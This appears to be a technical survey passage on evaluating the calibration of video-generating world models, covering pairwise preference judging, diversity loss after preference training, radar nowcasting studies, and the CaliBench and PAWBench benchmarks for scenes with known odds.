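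Best-of-$K$ metrics are useful for testing coverage, because more rollouts won't hide the failure of a model that never generates a right-going ball. PAWBench similarly checks whether a model ever produces each possible outcome. Very small differences between models may not be meaningful, however. Finet and colleagues note that leading pedestrian models often differ by only a few centimetres, which sensor noise could explain, and that simple linear models can do surprisingly well.

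One recommendation is to plot the error against $K$ instead of reporting one value. At the fork, the error for "always left" stays at 30%. The correct model's error is 42% with one rollout, 21% with two and 8% with four. A 50/50 model starts at 50%, and its error doesn't fall below the correct model's until $K=4$. Thiede and Brahma recommend also reporting the log-likelihood of the recorded position at each time step, which penalises the excess spread that a large $K$ can reward.

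## Pairwise preference

In a pairwise preference test, two systems receive the same image and prompt, and a judge picks the better of the two resulting videos. The test doesn't need a recording of what actually happened next. The judge may be a person or a model that accepts video. A system's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins, usually with a tie counted as half a win.

To rank more than two systems, testers often fit the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each system $i$ a rating $R_i$ and assumes that

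$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_i - R_j)/400}}.$$

The 400 is a convention from Elo ratings in chess. Equal ratings mean even chances, and a lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of 64%.

### Why a single video can be the best strategy

Let $q(y)$ be the probability that a system generates video $y$, and $r(z)$ the probability that its opponent generates video $z$. Let $w(y,z)$ be the probability that the judge prefers $y$ to $z$. The system's expected win rate is

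$$W = \sum_y q(y)\,v(y), \qquad v(y) = \sum_z r(z)\,w(y,z).$$

Here $v(y)$ is the win rate of a system that always generates $y$. The overall win rate is a weighted average of these values, so always generating the video with the highest $v$ is at least as good as any mixture. This holds for each prompt separately and for any number of fixed opponents.

For the fork, suppose that all the videos are equally realistic, that judges prefer a left-going ball to a right-going one with probability $s$, and that they split evenly when both balls go the same way. If the two systems send the ball left with probabilities $q$ and $r$, the first system's win rate is

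$$W = \tfrac12 + \left(s - \tfrac12\right)(q - r).$$

The true probability of left is missing from this formula. It can affect the result only by influencing what the judges prefer.

| Judges | $s$ | "Always left" against the correct model | Half and half against the correct model | "Always right" against the correct model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer the likelier outcome 80% of the time | 0.8 | 59% | 44% | 29% |
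| See the recorded future and pick the video that matches it | 0.7 | 56% | 46% | 36% |
| Don't care which outcome they see | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Prefer the rarer outcome 80% of the time | 0.2 | 41% | 56% | 71% |

In the first row, "always left" beats the correct model by 59% to 41%, an Elo lead of 63 points. More comparisons would only make this result more certain. Showing the judges what really happened wouldn't correct the ranking, because "always left" matches the recording more often than the correct model does. Indifferent judges produce a tie between all the models, so their choices give no information about probabilities. The last row might apply to a video of somebody flipping a bottle, since it is more fun to watch the bottle land upright than fall over.

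The argument can fail if opponents adapt. If judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, an opponent can beat any system that always produces the same output, so a system does better by randomizing among the three. But the best probabilities depend on how strong the judges' preferences are, not on how often A, B and C happen.

### Do judges prefer likely outcomes?

The best evidence comes from text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, use the term "typicality bias" for a tendency to prefer familiar text. In their model, a rater's reward for answer $y$ to a given prompt is

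$$\text{reward}(y) = u(y) + \alpha \ln p_0(y) + \text{noise},$$

where $u(y)$ is the answer's real usefulness and $p_0(y)$ is the probability that a language model gives to the answer before any preference training. A positive $\alpha$ means that raters favour typical answers. To estimate it, they took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with an uncertainty of 0.07.

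This is indirect evidence of the bias, because two equally correct answers can still differ in clarity or detail, and clear writing may also be more predictable. It is even weaker evidence that people prefer likely physical outcomes, because it concerns familiar wording. If a weight of 0.6 applied to the fork, judges would prefer left about 62% of the time, and "always left" would beat the correct model by 54% to 46%. The 80% in the example is therefore probably high. A direct test would show people two equally realistic videos that differ only in outcome.

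Some instructions given to video judges favour ordinary outcomes. *VideoScore2* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to score videos from 1 to 5 on visual quality, match to the prompt, and physical or common-sense consistency, using 27,168 videos that people had scored. For consistency, these people followed a checklist that included looking for "counterintuitive scenes, and anything weird and abnormal". This is a sensible way to find melting hands and floating cups, but someone following it might also mark down a rare but possible event.

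Model judges have further biases. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that language reward models, which are trained to predict people's preferences, give scores that correlate with how likely a text is under particular language models. *BiasReducer* (2026) lists, among other biases, a preference for assertive language even when the confidence is unwarranted.

The assumption that judges split evenly on identical videos can also fail. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), most of the tested models favoured option C whatever the options contained. In a comparison of two videos, this is easy to fix by showing each video equally often in each position, so that a preference for one position cancels out when the videos are identical.

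### Diversity after preference training

Developers also train generators on preferences. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a reward model on people's choices and then train the generator to get high rewards, with a penalty of $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original generator. Under Zhang and colleagues' model of the reward, the best generator is

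$$p^*(y) \propto p_0(y)^{\gamma}\, e^{\,u(y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

Suppose the original generator has the correct probabilities for the fork and both outcomes are equally useful. If $\alpha = \beta$, then $\gamma = 2$ and the probability of left rises from 0.7 to $0.49/(0.49 + 0.09) \approx 0.84$. If $\alpha = 4\beta$, it rises to about 0.99. The penalty therefore prevents complete collapse, but it preserves the correct probabilities only if $\alpha$ is zero.

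Experiments with language models find a loss of diversity, though preference training is not the only cause. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the meaning of generated poems varied at successive stages of training Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model. The diversity score was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and 10.8% after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. DPO roughly halved the score, but supervised fine-tuning had already lowered it by a larger amount. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are more diverse than their target, depending on the dataset.

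In the language experiment closest to the fork, a model is asked to choose between options with equal probability. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. In theory, raising the sampling temperature to $\gamma$ could undo the sharpening, since it exactly reverses the exponent when the options are equally useful. But for some prompts the favoured option led by more than 14 units of log-probability, or odds of over a million to one. A temperature of 2 would still leave odds of about 1,100 to one.

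In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained the image generator FLUX.1 Dev in several ways on the reward model HPS-v2.1. They then tested the resulting models on 3,200 prompts that asked for a wide range of faces, styles, layouts and lighting.

| Model | HPS-v2.1 reward | Style coverage | Layout variety | Photographic variety |
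|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

The two models with the highest rewards lost diversity on every measure. Flow-GRPO lost the most, although its design includes a KL penalty. Chen and colleagues say the strength of this penalty has to be tuned by trial and error. Their method, D²-Align, learns a correction for the reward model's biases and then trains the generator on the corrected reward. It raised the reward by less but kept or increased diversity, so preference training doesn't have to make a model's outputs less diverse.

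However, the prompts in these tests explicitly asked for different things. A model that draws the same face for every description is bad at following instructions, which is a different fault from producing only one outcome when several are possible. Comparing many images from one prompt would test for the second fault more directly.

A developer can narrow the output without any training. Best-of-$N$ sampling, which He and colleagues ran with their video judge, generates $N$ videos and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose a correct generator shows a ball going left in 70% of its videos and right in the rest. If the judge always scored left-going balls slightly higher, sampling with $N = 5$ would show the ball going left unless it went right in all five videos, so the probability of left would rise to $1 - 0.3^5$, or 99.8%. If the judge had no preference for either direction, the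 probability would stay at 70%.

### WorldRewardBench

WorldRewardBench collects preferences between videos that were meant to show what happens next. It is part of *WorldReasonBench* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a larger benchmark with 436 test cases. Each case has a starting image and an instruction, such as to show what happens when a person quickly pulls away a tablecloth.

For each selected case, Wu and colleagues sampled eight videos from a pool of 11 generators. Fifteen trained annotators rated videos one at a time, from 1 to 5, on reasoning quality (whether the intended change happened), temporal consistency and visual aesthetics. Wu and colleagues combined the ratings with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, then derived about 6,000 preferences by comparing the totals for videos of the same case, without asking anyone to choose between two videos directly. They counted differences below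 0.1 as ties and computed an Elo rating for each generator using a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows for ties.

Seedance 2.0 had the highest rating, 1,471, followed by Veo 3.1 Fast with 1,253. The gap implies that Seedance would win 78% of comparisons between the two, ignoring ties. LTX 2.3 had the lowest rating, 587.

These ratings are good evidence about which generators make convincing videos of the requested event, but not about probabilities. A generator's average rating is linear in its sampling probabilities, so the best strategy for each case is again to always produce the same video. That is appropriate when a case has one right answer, such as showing tomorrow's date on a calendar. A generator that always showed the most likely result would also be following the instruction in prompts about what is "likely to happen" after an earthquake or many days of rain.

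Wu and colleagues also tested how well models could replace the human judges. Excluding ties, the best model agreed with the human preference in 74% of pairs. A model judge that compared two videos at once was 89% accurate when the human scores differed by more than 1.5 points, but 48% accurate when they differed by at most 0.5. This judge's Elo ratings put two versions of Sora 2 at the top, though people had ranked them fifth and sixth. Wu and colleagues think one reason is that the judge was given only eight frames per video. Sora's clips were longer, so their frames covered more events, and the judge often treated this as evidence of better reasoning.

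In a different automatic method, one model answered specific questions about each video, such as whether events occurred in the right order, and a second model checked the answers. The resulting scores had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the human Elo ratings, compared with 0.80 for the pairwise judge.

### Expert preferences for radar nowcasts

DeepMind and the Met Office used both expert preferences and probabilistic scores to evaluate DGMR, a generative model that predicts rain over the next 90 minutes. *Skilful precipitation nowcasting using deep generative models of radar* (Ravuri, Lenc and colleagues, 2021) introduced the model. Physics-based weather models do poorly at such short range. Earlier neural networks predicted light rain well, but their forecasts became blurry over time and missed heavy rain.

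DGMR takes four radar maps from the previous 20 minutes and random inputs, and generates 18 more maps at five-minute intervals. Two other networks, called discriminators, learn to distinguish generated maps and sequences from real ones, while DGMR learns to generate ones that they classify as real. Training also penalises the absolute difference, at each grid point, between the recorded rain and the average of six generated futures. DeepMind and the Met Office trained the model on UK radar from 2016 to 2018 and tested it on 2019.

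Fifty-six Met Office meteorologists took part in the preference study. Each was asked to rank forecasts by accuracy and value for a different set of 20 cases of medium or heavy rain. For each case they saw the starting radar map, the recorded rain after 30, 60 and 90 minutes, and one forecast from each of three unnamed methods in random order. The three methods were the model being tested, PySTEPS, which is a standard ensemble system that moves the existing rain along with random variations, and a neural network based on axial attention.

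The meteorologists put DGMR first in 89% of the medium-rain cases and 90% of the heavy-rain cases. In interviews, ten of them described the axial attention forecasts as "too bland" and said that PySTEPS misplaced the rain and made it too intense. Ravuri and colleagues concluded from the interviews that visual realism alone had not swayed them.

The probabilistic scores agreed in part with the experts' preferences. At single grid points, 1 km apart, the three methods had similar CRPS. Over larger areas, axial attention did much worse than DGMR and PySTEPS, which were both strong, and DGMR was better than PySTEPS at predicting the maximum rainfall. DGMR's 20-member ensemble also had the highest economic value in a simple model of people deciding whether to act on a warning. The experts' low opinion of axial attention therefore matched its CRPS over larger areas, but CRPS gave much less support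 to their strong preference for DGMR over PySTEPS.

*Skillful Precipitation Nowcasting using Deep Generative Models of Radar* (2021), an earlier version of the paper, reports that rank histograms showed less spread in DGMR's ensemble than in PySTEPS's. The experts could not have detected this fault because they saw only one forecast from each method. The training penalty may have contributed to the fault. At the fork, the expected absolute error of the ensemble average is 0.42 for a correct model and 0.30 for "always left", so this penalty alone would favour collapse.

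The experts ranked an uncorrected version of DGMR. The final paper includes a correction that doubles the standard deviation of the model's random inputs and multiplies the starting radar map by a random factor. The corrected model's reliability diagrams and rank histograms were at least as good as those of the other methods.

The study also shows that expert preference can reveal flaws that a probabilistic score misses. CRPS at single grid points barely separated DGMR from axial attention, because it doesn't test whether neighbouring points form a realistic pattern of rain, but the meteorologists saw the difference at once. The axial attention forecast showed the most probable rainfall at each point, and a map made this way may not look like any pattern that could actually occur. Experts penalise such maps, but they would not penalise a model that produced the same realistic map every time.

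Later systems were also designed to predict the movement of rain more realistically. *Skilful nowcasting of extreme precipitation with NowcastNet* describes one that combines a generative network with a physical model of how rain moves and changes.

### Showing judges whole ensembles

Showing the judge several rollouts from each system can make preference tests sensitive to probability. The linearity argument still applies, but to whole ensembles, and the best ensemble can contain more than one outcome.

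Suppose a judge knows that the ball goes left 70% of the time, sees ten rollouts from each of two models, and picks the set whose split is closer to seven left and three right, tossing a coin if the sets are equally close. The correct model then wins 96% of comparisons against an "always left" model and 71% against a model that sends the ball left half the time. When the judges in the first row of the table compared single videos, the correct model won 41% and 56%, respectively.

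A judge who doesn't know the odds may simply reward variety, and one who does is hardly needed, since a tester could count the outcomes and compute a score. People can recognise variety, though. For each task, Zhang and colleagues asked 30 annotators to rate pairs of outputs from the same prompting method on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Pairs of jokes averaged 1.83 when a language model wrote them one at a time, and 3.01 when it listed several jokes with their probabilities. Agreement between annotators was high for jokes and stories and moderate for poems.

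Judges who see several samples from each generator could identify one that sends every ball left, as a diversity metric could, but they could not check whether a generator that sends balls both left and right does so with the correct probabilities. For weather and traffic, experts could compare each ensemble with the recorded future, but they would need many cases, as a scoring rule does.

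## Tests against known probabilities

Testers know the odds of a coin flip or die roll, so they need neither a judge nor a recording. Two benchmarks from August 2026, CaliBench and PAWBench, use scenes with known odds to test video generators. In both benchmarks, the models produced some outcomes far too often and others rarely or never.

### CaliBench

Sadeghi and colleagues work at Odyssey, a company that builds world models. They tested six image-to-video models from other developers on nine scenes. Each model generated 32 videos per scene from the same picture and prompt, with a different random seed each time. The scenes were:

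- two Galton boards, in which a ball bounces through ten rows of pegs into one of 11 bins, with a 24.6% chance of reaching the middle one
- a ball at a symmetric fork, a person at a T-junction and a double pendulum, each with a 50% chance of left
- a six-sided die, the suit of a playing card and a lottery ball numbered from 1 to 20, each with equally likely outcomes
- a European roulette wheel, where red and black each have 18 of the 37 pockets and green has one.

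Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model that accepts images and video, classified each outcome three times, and the majority label counted. It could also label an outcome unclear, for example because several balls appeared or a card showed two suits.

To compare the readable videos with the true probabilities, Sadeghi and colleagues used the total variation distance. If $\hat p_i$ is the observed share of outcome $i$ and $p_i$ is its true probability, the distance is

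$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac12 \sum_i |\hat p_i - p_i|.$$

The total variation distance between two distributions is the smallest share of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. At a fork where 70% of balls go left, a model that always sends the ball left has a distance of 0.3, and a model that sends half the balls each way has a distance of 0.2. For a fair die, a model that always rolls the same face has a distance of 5/6, or about 0.83. Calculating this distance requires the true probabilities, whereas a proper scoring rule can work from recorded outcomes alone.

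Even a perfect model will usually have a distance above zero, because 32 balls rarely split exactly 16–16. Like the uncorrected Brier score, the distance is biased upwards in small samples. With 32 readable videos, a perfect model would average 0.07 at the fork, 0.16 for the die and 0.32 for the lottery. The noise is greater with fewer videos. NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 Super had a lottery distance of 0.70, but only seven of its lottery videos were readable, and a perfect model would also average 0.70 with seven.

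To find out which deviations were too large to be chance, Sadeghi and colleagues used a chi-squared test. It compares the observed count $O_i$ of each outcome with the expected count $E_i$:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_i \frac{(O_i - E_i)^2}{E_i}.$$

They then drew 50,000 sets of outcomes from the true probabilities and checked how often chance alone produced a value at least as large as the observed one. Dividing by $E_i$ makes the test sensitive to rare outcomes. On the roulette wheel, Seedance 2.0 and Veo 3.1 had almost the same distance, 0.12 and 0.11, but only Seedance's result was significant. The ball landed on green in 4 of Seedance's 27 readable videos, when the expected number was less than one.

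Ten of the 54 combinations of model and scene had three or fewer readable videos, too few to test. After a correction for the number of tests, 28 of the other 44 were significantly miscalibrated.

| Model | Distance, fork | Distance, die | Distance, lottery | Readable videos, all scenes | Combined score (mnTV) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 78% | 0.39 |
| Runway Gen-4.5 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 57% | 0.48 |
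| HappyHorse 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 76% | 0.54 |
| Wan 2.7 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 74% | 0.58 |
| Cosmos 3 Super | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.70 | 40% | 0.63 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 62% | 0.65 |
| Perfect model, all videos readable | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 100% | about 0 |

The most common fault was mode collapse, in which a generator produces only one or a few of the possible outcomes. Veo's die showed the same face in all 32 videos, and its walker always turned the same way at the T-junction. HappyHorse drew the same ball in all 25 of its readable lottery videos, which gives a lottery distance of 0.95. Most models also sent too many balls to the middle of the Galton boards.

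HappyHorse's readable fork videos nevertheless split exactly in half, so a good result on one scene is a poor guide to the next. No model was best on every scene. All six failed on the double pendulum because its rods kept bending, breaking or multiplying, and no model produced more than three readable videos of it.

#### The combined score

The last column of the table is the mean normalised total variation, or mnTV. For each scene, Sadeghi and colleagues first subtract the distance that a perfect model would average with the same number of readable videos, and rescale:

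$$e = \frac{\mathrm{TV} - \mathrm{TV}_{\text{noise}}}{1 - \mathrm{TV}_{\text{noise}}}.$$

If $\rho$ is the share of readable videos, the scene's score is

$$s = (1-\rho) + \rho\, e,$$

and mnTV is the average of $s$ over the nine scenes. An unreadable video therefore costs as much as an outcome that could never happen. In simulations, a perfect model with no unreadable videos scored between −0.04 and 0.04 in 95% of cases, so the actual scores of 0.39 to 0.65 are far outside the range of chance.

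The fork shows how the two parts of the score combine. Wan's 32 videos were all readable and split 24–8, which gives a score of 0.19. Cosmos 3 Super scored 0.14. Five of its videos were unreadable, which added 0.16. In the rest, the balls split 15–12, which took off about 0.02 because it is closer to even than a perfect model would average.

### Where the collapse comes from

One cause is the starting picture, which showed only the one and five faces of the die, the same faces that the models favoured. Sadeghi and colleagues also asked for particular faces in the prompt, generating five videos per face. Seedance showed a two in 60% of videos when the prompt asked for it, but in only 3% when the prompt didn't specify a face. It can therefore draw a two, but does so too rarely when not asked. HappyHorse never showed a two, three, four or six, even on request, so it may be unable to draw the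 hidden faces.

Another cause is classifier-free guidance, a setting that makes a generator follow its prompt more closely. Most video generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and turn it into a video in many small steps. With guidance, the network calculates each step twice, once with the prompt $c$ and once without it, and then exaggerates the difference:

$$v_\gamma(x \mid c) = \gamma\, v(x \mid c) + (1-\gamma)\, v(x).$$

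Here $x$ is the partly finished video and $v$ is the direction of the next step. A guidance strength $\gamma$ of 1 uses the prompted direction unchanged, and higher values go beyond it. A common approximation is that guided sampling draws from a distribution proportional to $p(x \mid c)^{\gamma}\, p(x)^{1-\gamma}$. If the ball goes left 70% of the time with the prompt and 50% without it, the approximation gives a probability of going left of 84% at a strength of 2 and over 99% at a strength of 6.

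Cosmos 3 Super was the only one of the six models with an adjustable guidance strength. Sadeghi and colleagues varied it for the die, using clips of 2.5 seconds instead of five:

| Guidance strength | Readable videos | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 66% | 0.17 |
| 1.5 | 78% | 0.17 |
| 3.0 | 97% | 0.34 |
| 4.5 | 100% | 0.26 |
| 6.0 (default) | 97% | 0.31 |
| 7.5 | 100% | 0.45 |
| 9.0 | 100% | 0.51 |

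At the two lowest guidance strengths, the distance is no larger than chance would produce with so few readable videos. At 3.0 and above, every result is significantly miscalibrated, and a six almost never appears. Lower guidance therefore seems to improve the probabilities but also to produce more broken videos. Sadeghi and colleagues conclude that reducing guidance can close the gap entirely. That conclusion is too strong for a test of one model on one scene, since a moderate bias could easily go undetected in 21 readable videos.

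The approximate formula is also incomplete. It predicts that guidance will leave an even split unchanged if the model also splits evenly without the prompt. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) solves a simplified version of the process exactly and finds that guidance also pulls samples towards the output that the model would generate from zero noise. The paper tests this on an image generator, using prompts that gave a nearly even split between two results, such as a subject facing left or right. As guidance rose, the result matching the zero-noise image became more common, although the other never disappeared. If video generators behave the same way, strong guidance could unbalance a fair fork even when the underlying model has the right odds.

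Speeding up a generator can have a similar effect. Developers often do this by training a fast model to imitate a slow one in far fewer steps. *Uncertainty DMD* (2026) reports that a common training method pushes the fast model towards the slow model's most probable outputs, so different seeds can produce similar layouts and movements early in a video.

### PAWBench

Pu and colleagues tested eleven video generators on 50 scenes, with 50 rollouts per scene. In 25 of the scenes, such as coin tosses, spinners and blind draws, the true probabilities can be worked out by symmetry or counting. For these scenes, they report the total variation distance between the generated and true distributions, multiplied by 100, so a 70/30 split where the truth is 50/50 scores 20 points.

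The other 25 scenes, which have no reference probabilities, involve collisions, unstable objects, animals or changing materials. For these, Pu and colleagues measured coverage, the share of possible outcomes that appeared at least once. Like a diversity metric, coverage doesn't test whether the probabilities are right, so they report it separately.

Gemini 3.5 Flash read the outcomes. Both measures ignore unreadable videos, but a scene counts only if at least 20 of its 50 videos are readable. Six of the eleven models show the range of results:

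| Model | Average distance | Scenes that counted | Average coverage | Scenes that counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 3 Super | 20.5 | 80% | 55.2% | 92% |
| MiniMax H3 | 24.2 | 68% | 48.7% | 92% |
| LTX-2.3 | 30.1 | 24% | 71.7% | 72% |
| Seedance 2 | 30.5 | 100% | 50.9% | 84% |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 35.4 | 88% | 41.8% | 100% |
| HappyHorse | 43.1 | 92% | 47.1% | 100% |

The average distance over all eleven models was 31.2 points. To find out how much of this was noise, Pu and colleagues replaced every readable outcome with a random draw from the true probabilities and recalculated the average. The simulated averages had a mean of 8.33 points and were below 9.22 in 99% of simulations. Each model's distance was also above the 99% limit of its own simulations, so sampling noise can't explain the gap.

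The coverage results have no such comparison. A perfect model would still miss an outcome with a true probability of 2% in about 36% of tests with 50 rollouts. Nobody knows the true probabilities in these scenes, so the coverage a perfect model should have can't be calculated. When Pu and colleagues increased the number of rollouts from 50 to 100 for four models, coverage kept rising for three of them, while the distances hardly changed.

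#### Changes that should and shouldn't matter

Pu and colleagues also made eight pairs of scenes to test whether a model's probabilities respond to the right things. In some pairs, the difference between the scenes affects the physics. For example, an upright pencil should fall left half the time when a hand lets go of it, while a pencil already leaning left should always fall left. Wan 2.2's upright pencil fell left in 33% of readable videos and its leaning pencil in 59%. That 26-point increase is in the right direction but only about half the 50 points expected.

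In other pairs, the change is irrelevant to the outcome. For example, Pu and colleagues added a sign beside a Galton board to suggest where the ball would land. The sign has no effect on the ball, but several models' predicted probabilities changed a lot. This may be because the models learned from captions and on-screen text, which usually contain information about what happens in a video.

### Three attempted remedies

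#### Prompts

A generator that rarely shows some outcome might show it when prompted to. Pu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 predict one possible outcome for each rollout and write a prompt requesting it. GPT-5.5 did not know the true probabilities, and its own predictions were 44.3 points away from them. Using GPT-5.5's prompts increased the average distance from the true probabilities for all four generators tested, from 20.5 to 31.6 points for Cosmos 3 Super.

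They then wrote the outcomes into the prompts in the correct proportions, so that 25 of 50 coin prompts specified heads. The average distance fell to 12.8 for Cosmos 3 Super and to between 10.8 and 18.0 for the four generators. Coverage also rose, from 55.2% to 87.3% for Cosmos. However, only 38% to 58% of the videos showed the outcome specified in the prompt, so some errors must have cancelled out.

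The averages are not perfectly comparable, because better prompts also made more scenes readable. With GPT-5.5's prompts, 23 of Wan 2.2's 25 scenes counted, up from 16, and the added scenes may be harder. The bigger problem is that the successful method requires someone to know the odds in advance. That person can pick an outcome at random according to those odds and ask the generator to show it, but then the forecast comes from the person rather than the model.

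#### Coupled noise

Diffusion models normally start each rollout from independent random noise. Pu and colleagues tried a method called Couple to Control, which makes the starting points more different from one another. For each group of five rollouts, it subtracts the group's average noise and rescales the result:

$$\tilde\epsilon_i = \sqrt{\tfrac{5}{4}}\left(\epsilon_i - \frac15\sum_{j=1}^{5}\epsilon_j\right).$$

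Each $\tilde\epsilon_i$ still has the standard normal distribution that the model expects, but any two in the same group have a correlation of −0.25.

Average coverage rose for all three models tested. For Cosmos 3 Super, it rose from 55.2% to 63.9%. The average distance fell only slightly for Cosmos (20.5 to 19.4) and Wan 2.2 (26.3 to 25.7). It fell more for LTX-2.3, from 30.1 to 19.9, but this compares an average over six scenes with an average over eight.

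Coupling the noise across rollouts can't correct a biased model, because each rollout still has the same distribution on its own. If a model sends the ball left 90% of the time at a fair fork, it will still send it left in 90% of coupled rollouts on average. Coupling can only spread the rollouts more evenly over the model's existing range.

#### Fine-tuning

Pu and colleagues fine-tuned five versions of Wan 2.2 on videos of falling pencils, using LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. Each training set had 2,000 examples, made by repeating the same 100 left-falling and 100 right-falling videos. The sets differed only in how often each direction occurred. The table gives the share of readable videos in which the pencil fell left.

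| Left-falling share of training examples | Upright pencil | Left-leaning pencil |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 33% | 59% |
| 0% | 0% | 3% |
| 20% | 32% | 50% |
| 50% | 74% | 81% |
| 80% | 98% | 100% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True probability | 50% | 100% |

The training mixture clearly affects the model's probabilities, but the model doesn't copy it exactly. After training on a balanced set, the model generated pencils that fell left 74% of the time. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) reports a more extreme example from robotics, in which diffusion models were trained to push a T-shaped block into position. Every training batch contained equal numbers of clockwise and anticlockwise pushes, yet across ten training runs, each trained model could settle almost entirely on one direction, and the direction differed between runs. The pencil's 74% may therefore depend partly on chance in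 that training run.

None of the five versions got both pencils right. Adding training examples in which the pencil fell left improved the results for the leaning pencil but eventually made them much worse for the upright one, unsurprisingly, since changing the overall proportion of outcomes doesn't teach a model how the outcome depends on the tilt.

### Why Cosmos 3 Super does well on one benchmark and badly on the other

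Cosmos 3 Super has the lowest average distance on PAWBench but the second-worst mnTV on CaliBench. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) lists the two benchmarks side by side and warns that their calibration targets and statistical tests differ. For Cosmos, the most important difference is how the benchmarks handle unreadable videos.

On CaliBench, 172 of the model's 288 videos were unreadable, and these account for 0.60 of its total mnTV of 0.63. PAWBench would exclude them when calculating the distance and drop the worst scenes entirely.

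Applying PAWBench's rule to CaliBench's published figures means dropping every scene in which fewer than 40% of a model's videos were readable and averaging the raw distances for the rest. Cosmos then moves from fifth place to first, with an average of 0.12 compared with 0.27 for Runway and 0.34 for Seedance. This overstates its lead, because only three scenes remain for Cosmos (the fork, the T-junction and the die), and two of them have just two outcomes. Runway averages 0.18 on those three scenes, so Cosmos is still first but by less.

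Either treatment can be right, depending on how the model is used. Someone who can inspect the videos and regenerate the broken ones may care mainly about the probabilities among the rest. But a model that breaks 60% of its videos is useless as a simulator for thousands of unattended tests, even if the outcomes in the other videos have the right probabilities.

### From dice to the world

Sadeghi (2026) argues in *Introducing CaliBench* that these results are a practical concern because a simulator that collapses to the most likely outcome would hide the rare, dangerous events that a safety test should reveal. This argument assumes that results from dice and forks generalize to streets and robots, which they may not for several reasons.

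#### Unreadable videos

Both benchmarks estimate a model's probabilities from the readable videos. This estimate is reliable only if a video's chance of being unreadable doesn't depend on its outcome. For example, suppose a ball should go left 70% of the time, and a generator makes half of its right-going videos unreadable but none of its left-going ones. If the generator had the correct odds, the ball would go left in 82% of the readable videos. If the generator actually sent the ball left only 54% of the time, the readable videos would show the correct 70%.

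Sadeghi and colleagues think that the breakages in their scenes are unrelated to the outcomes, but they also calculated how much the scores could change if this were false. For the cards, roulette, lottery and pendulum scenes, they assigned the unreadable videos to the outcomes that would make each model look best, and then to those that would make it look worst. Runway's mnTV could be as low as 0.08, which is still outside the range of a perfect model. Cosmos 3 Super's could be anywhere from 0.21 to 0.54, and Seedance's from 0.20 to 0.32. All six models therefore remain miscalibrated, but their ranking could change. The published scores are higher than even the worst cases because mnTV counts a broken video as an impossible outcome, while the worst case assigns it to a possible one.

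PAWBench can count a scene when 20 of its 50 videos are readable. If those 20 show 10 heads and 10 tails, the measured distance from a fair coin's probabilities is zero, but the true share of heads among all 50 attempts could be anywhere from 20% to 80%.

#### Automatic readers

Sadeghi and colleagues compared Gemini's answers with a person's on 162 videos and found 93.8% agreement. "Unreadable" counted as an answer, and eight of the ten disagreements were about whether a video was readable. Pu and colleagues showed 1,500 videos to seven people each. On the 888 videos for which both the people and the automatic reader gave a clear outcome, they agreed 81.3% of the time. On PAWBench, agreement was 92% when six or seven people chose the same outcome and 59% when only three or four did, so many of the disagreements concern videos that people also find ambiguous. The two studies' samples and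 rules differ too much to show which automatic reader is better.

Random reading errors would usually make a collapsed model look better. If a generator always sends the ball left at a fair fork and the reader gets 19% of the videos wrong, the reader will count 81% as left, and the distance will be 0.31 instead of 0.5. Reading errors could exaggerate the collapse only if the reader favoured particular answers. Outside researchers can't easily check whether this happened in PAWBench, because Pu and colleagues released the scenes and the code but not the generated videos.

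#### Small samples

With 32 readable videos, Sadeghi and colleagues' test has an 80% chance of detecting a distance from the known probabilities of 0.24 at the fork, 0.26 for the die and 0.49 on a Galton board. A model that sends 70% of balls left at a fair fork is at a distance of only 0.2, so the test would often miss the error. The 16 combinations without a significant result are therefore inconclusive.

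Results for single scenes can also change a lot between runs. When Sadeghi and colleagues reran Seedance at a higher resolution, its distance fell from 0.19 to 0.05 at the fork and rose from 0.40 to 0.64 in the lottery. The resolution may explain some of this, but chance alone could explain much of the change at the fork. The severe collapses are much more reliable findings, since a fair die would practically never show the same face 32 times in a row.

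#### Forecasts that respond to the scene

The correct answer for the fork, the T-junction and the pendulum is 50%, so a model that ignored the picture and predicted left half the time would pass all three tests. Testing whether a model's forecasts become sharper when the picture contains information requires changing the picture, for example by tilting the fork, and knowing how the probabilities should change.

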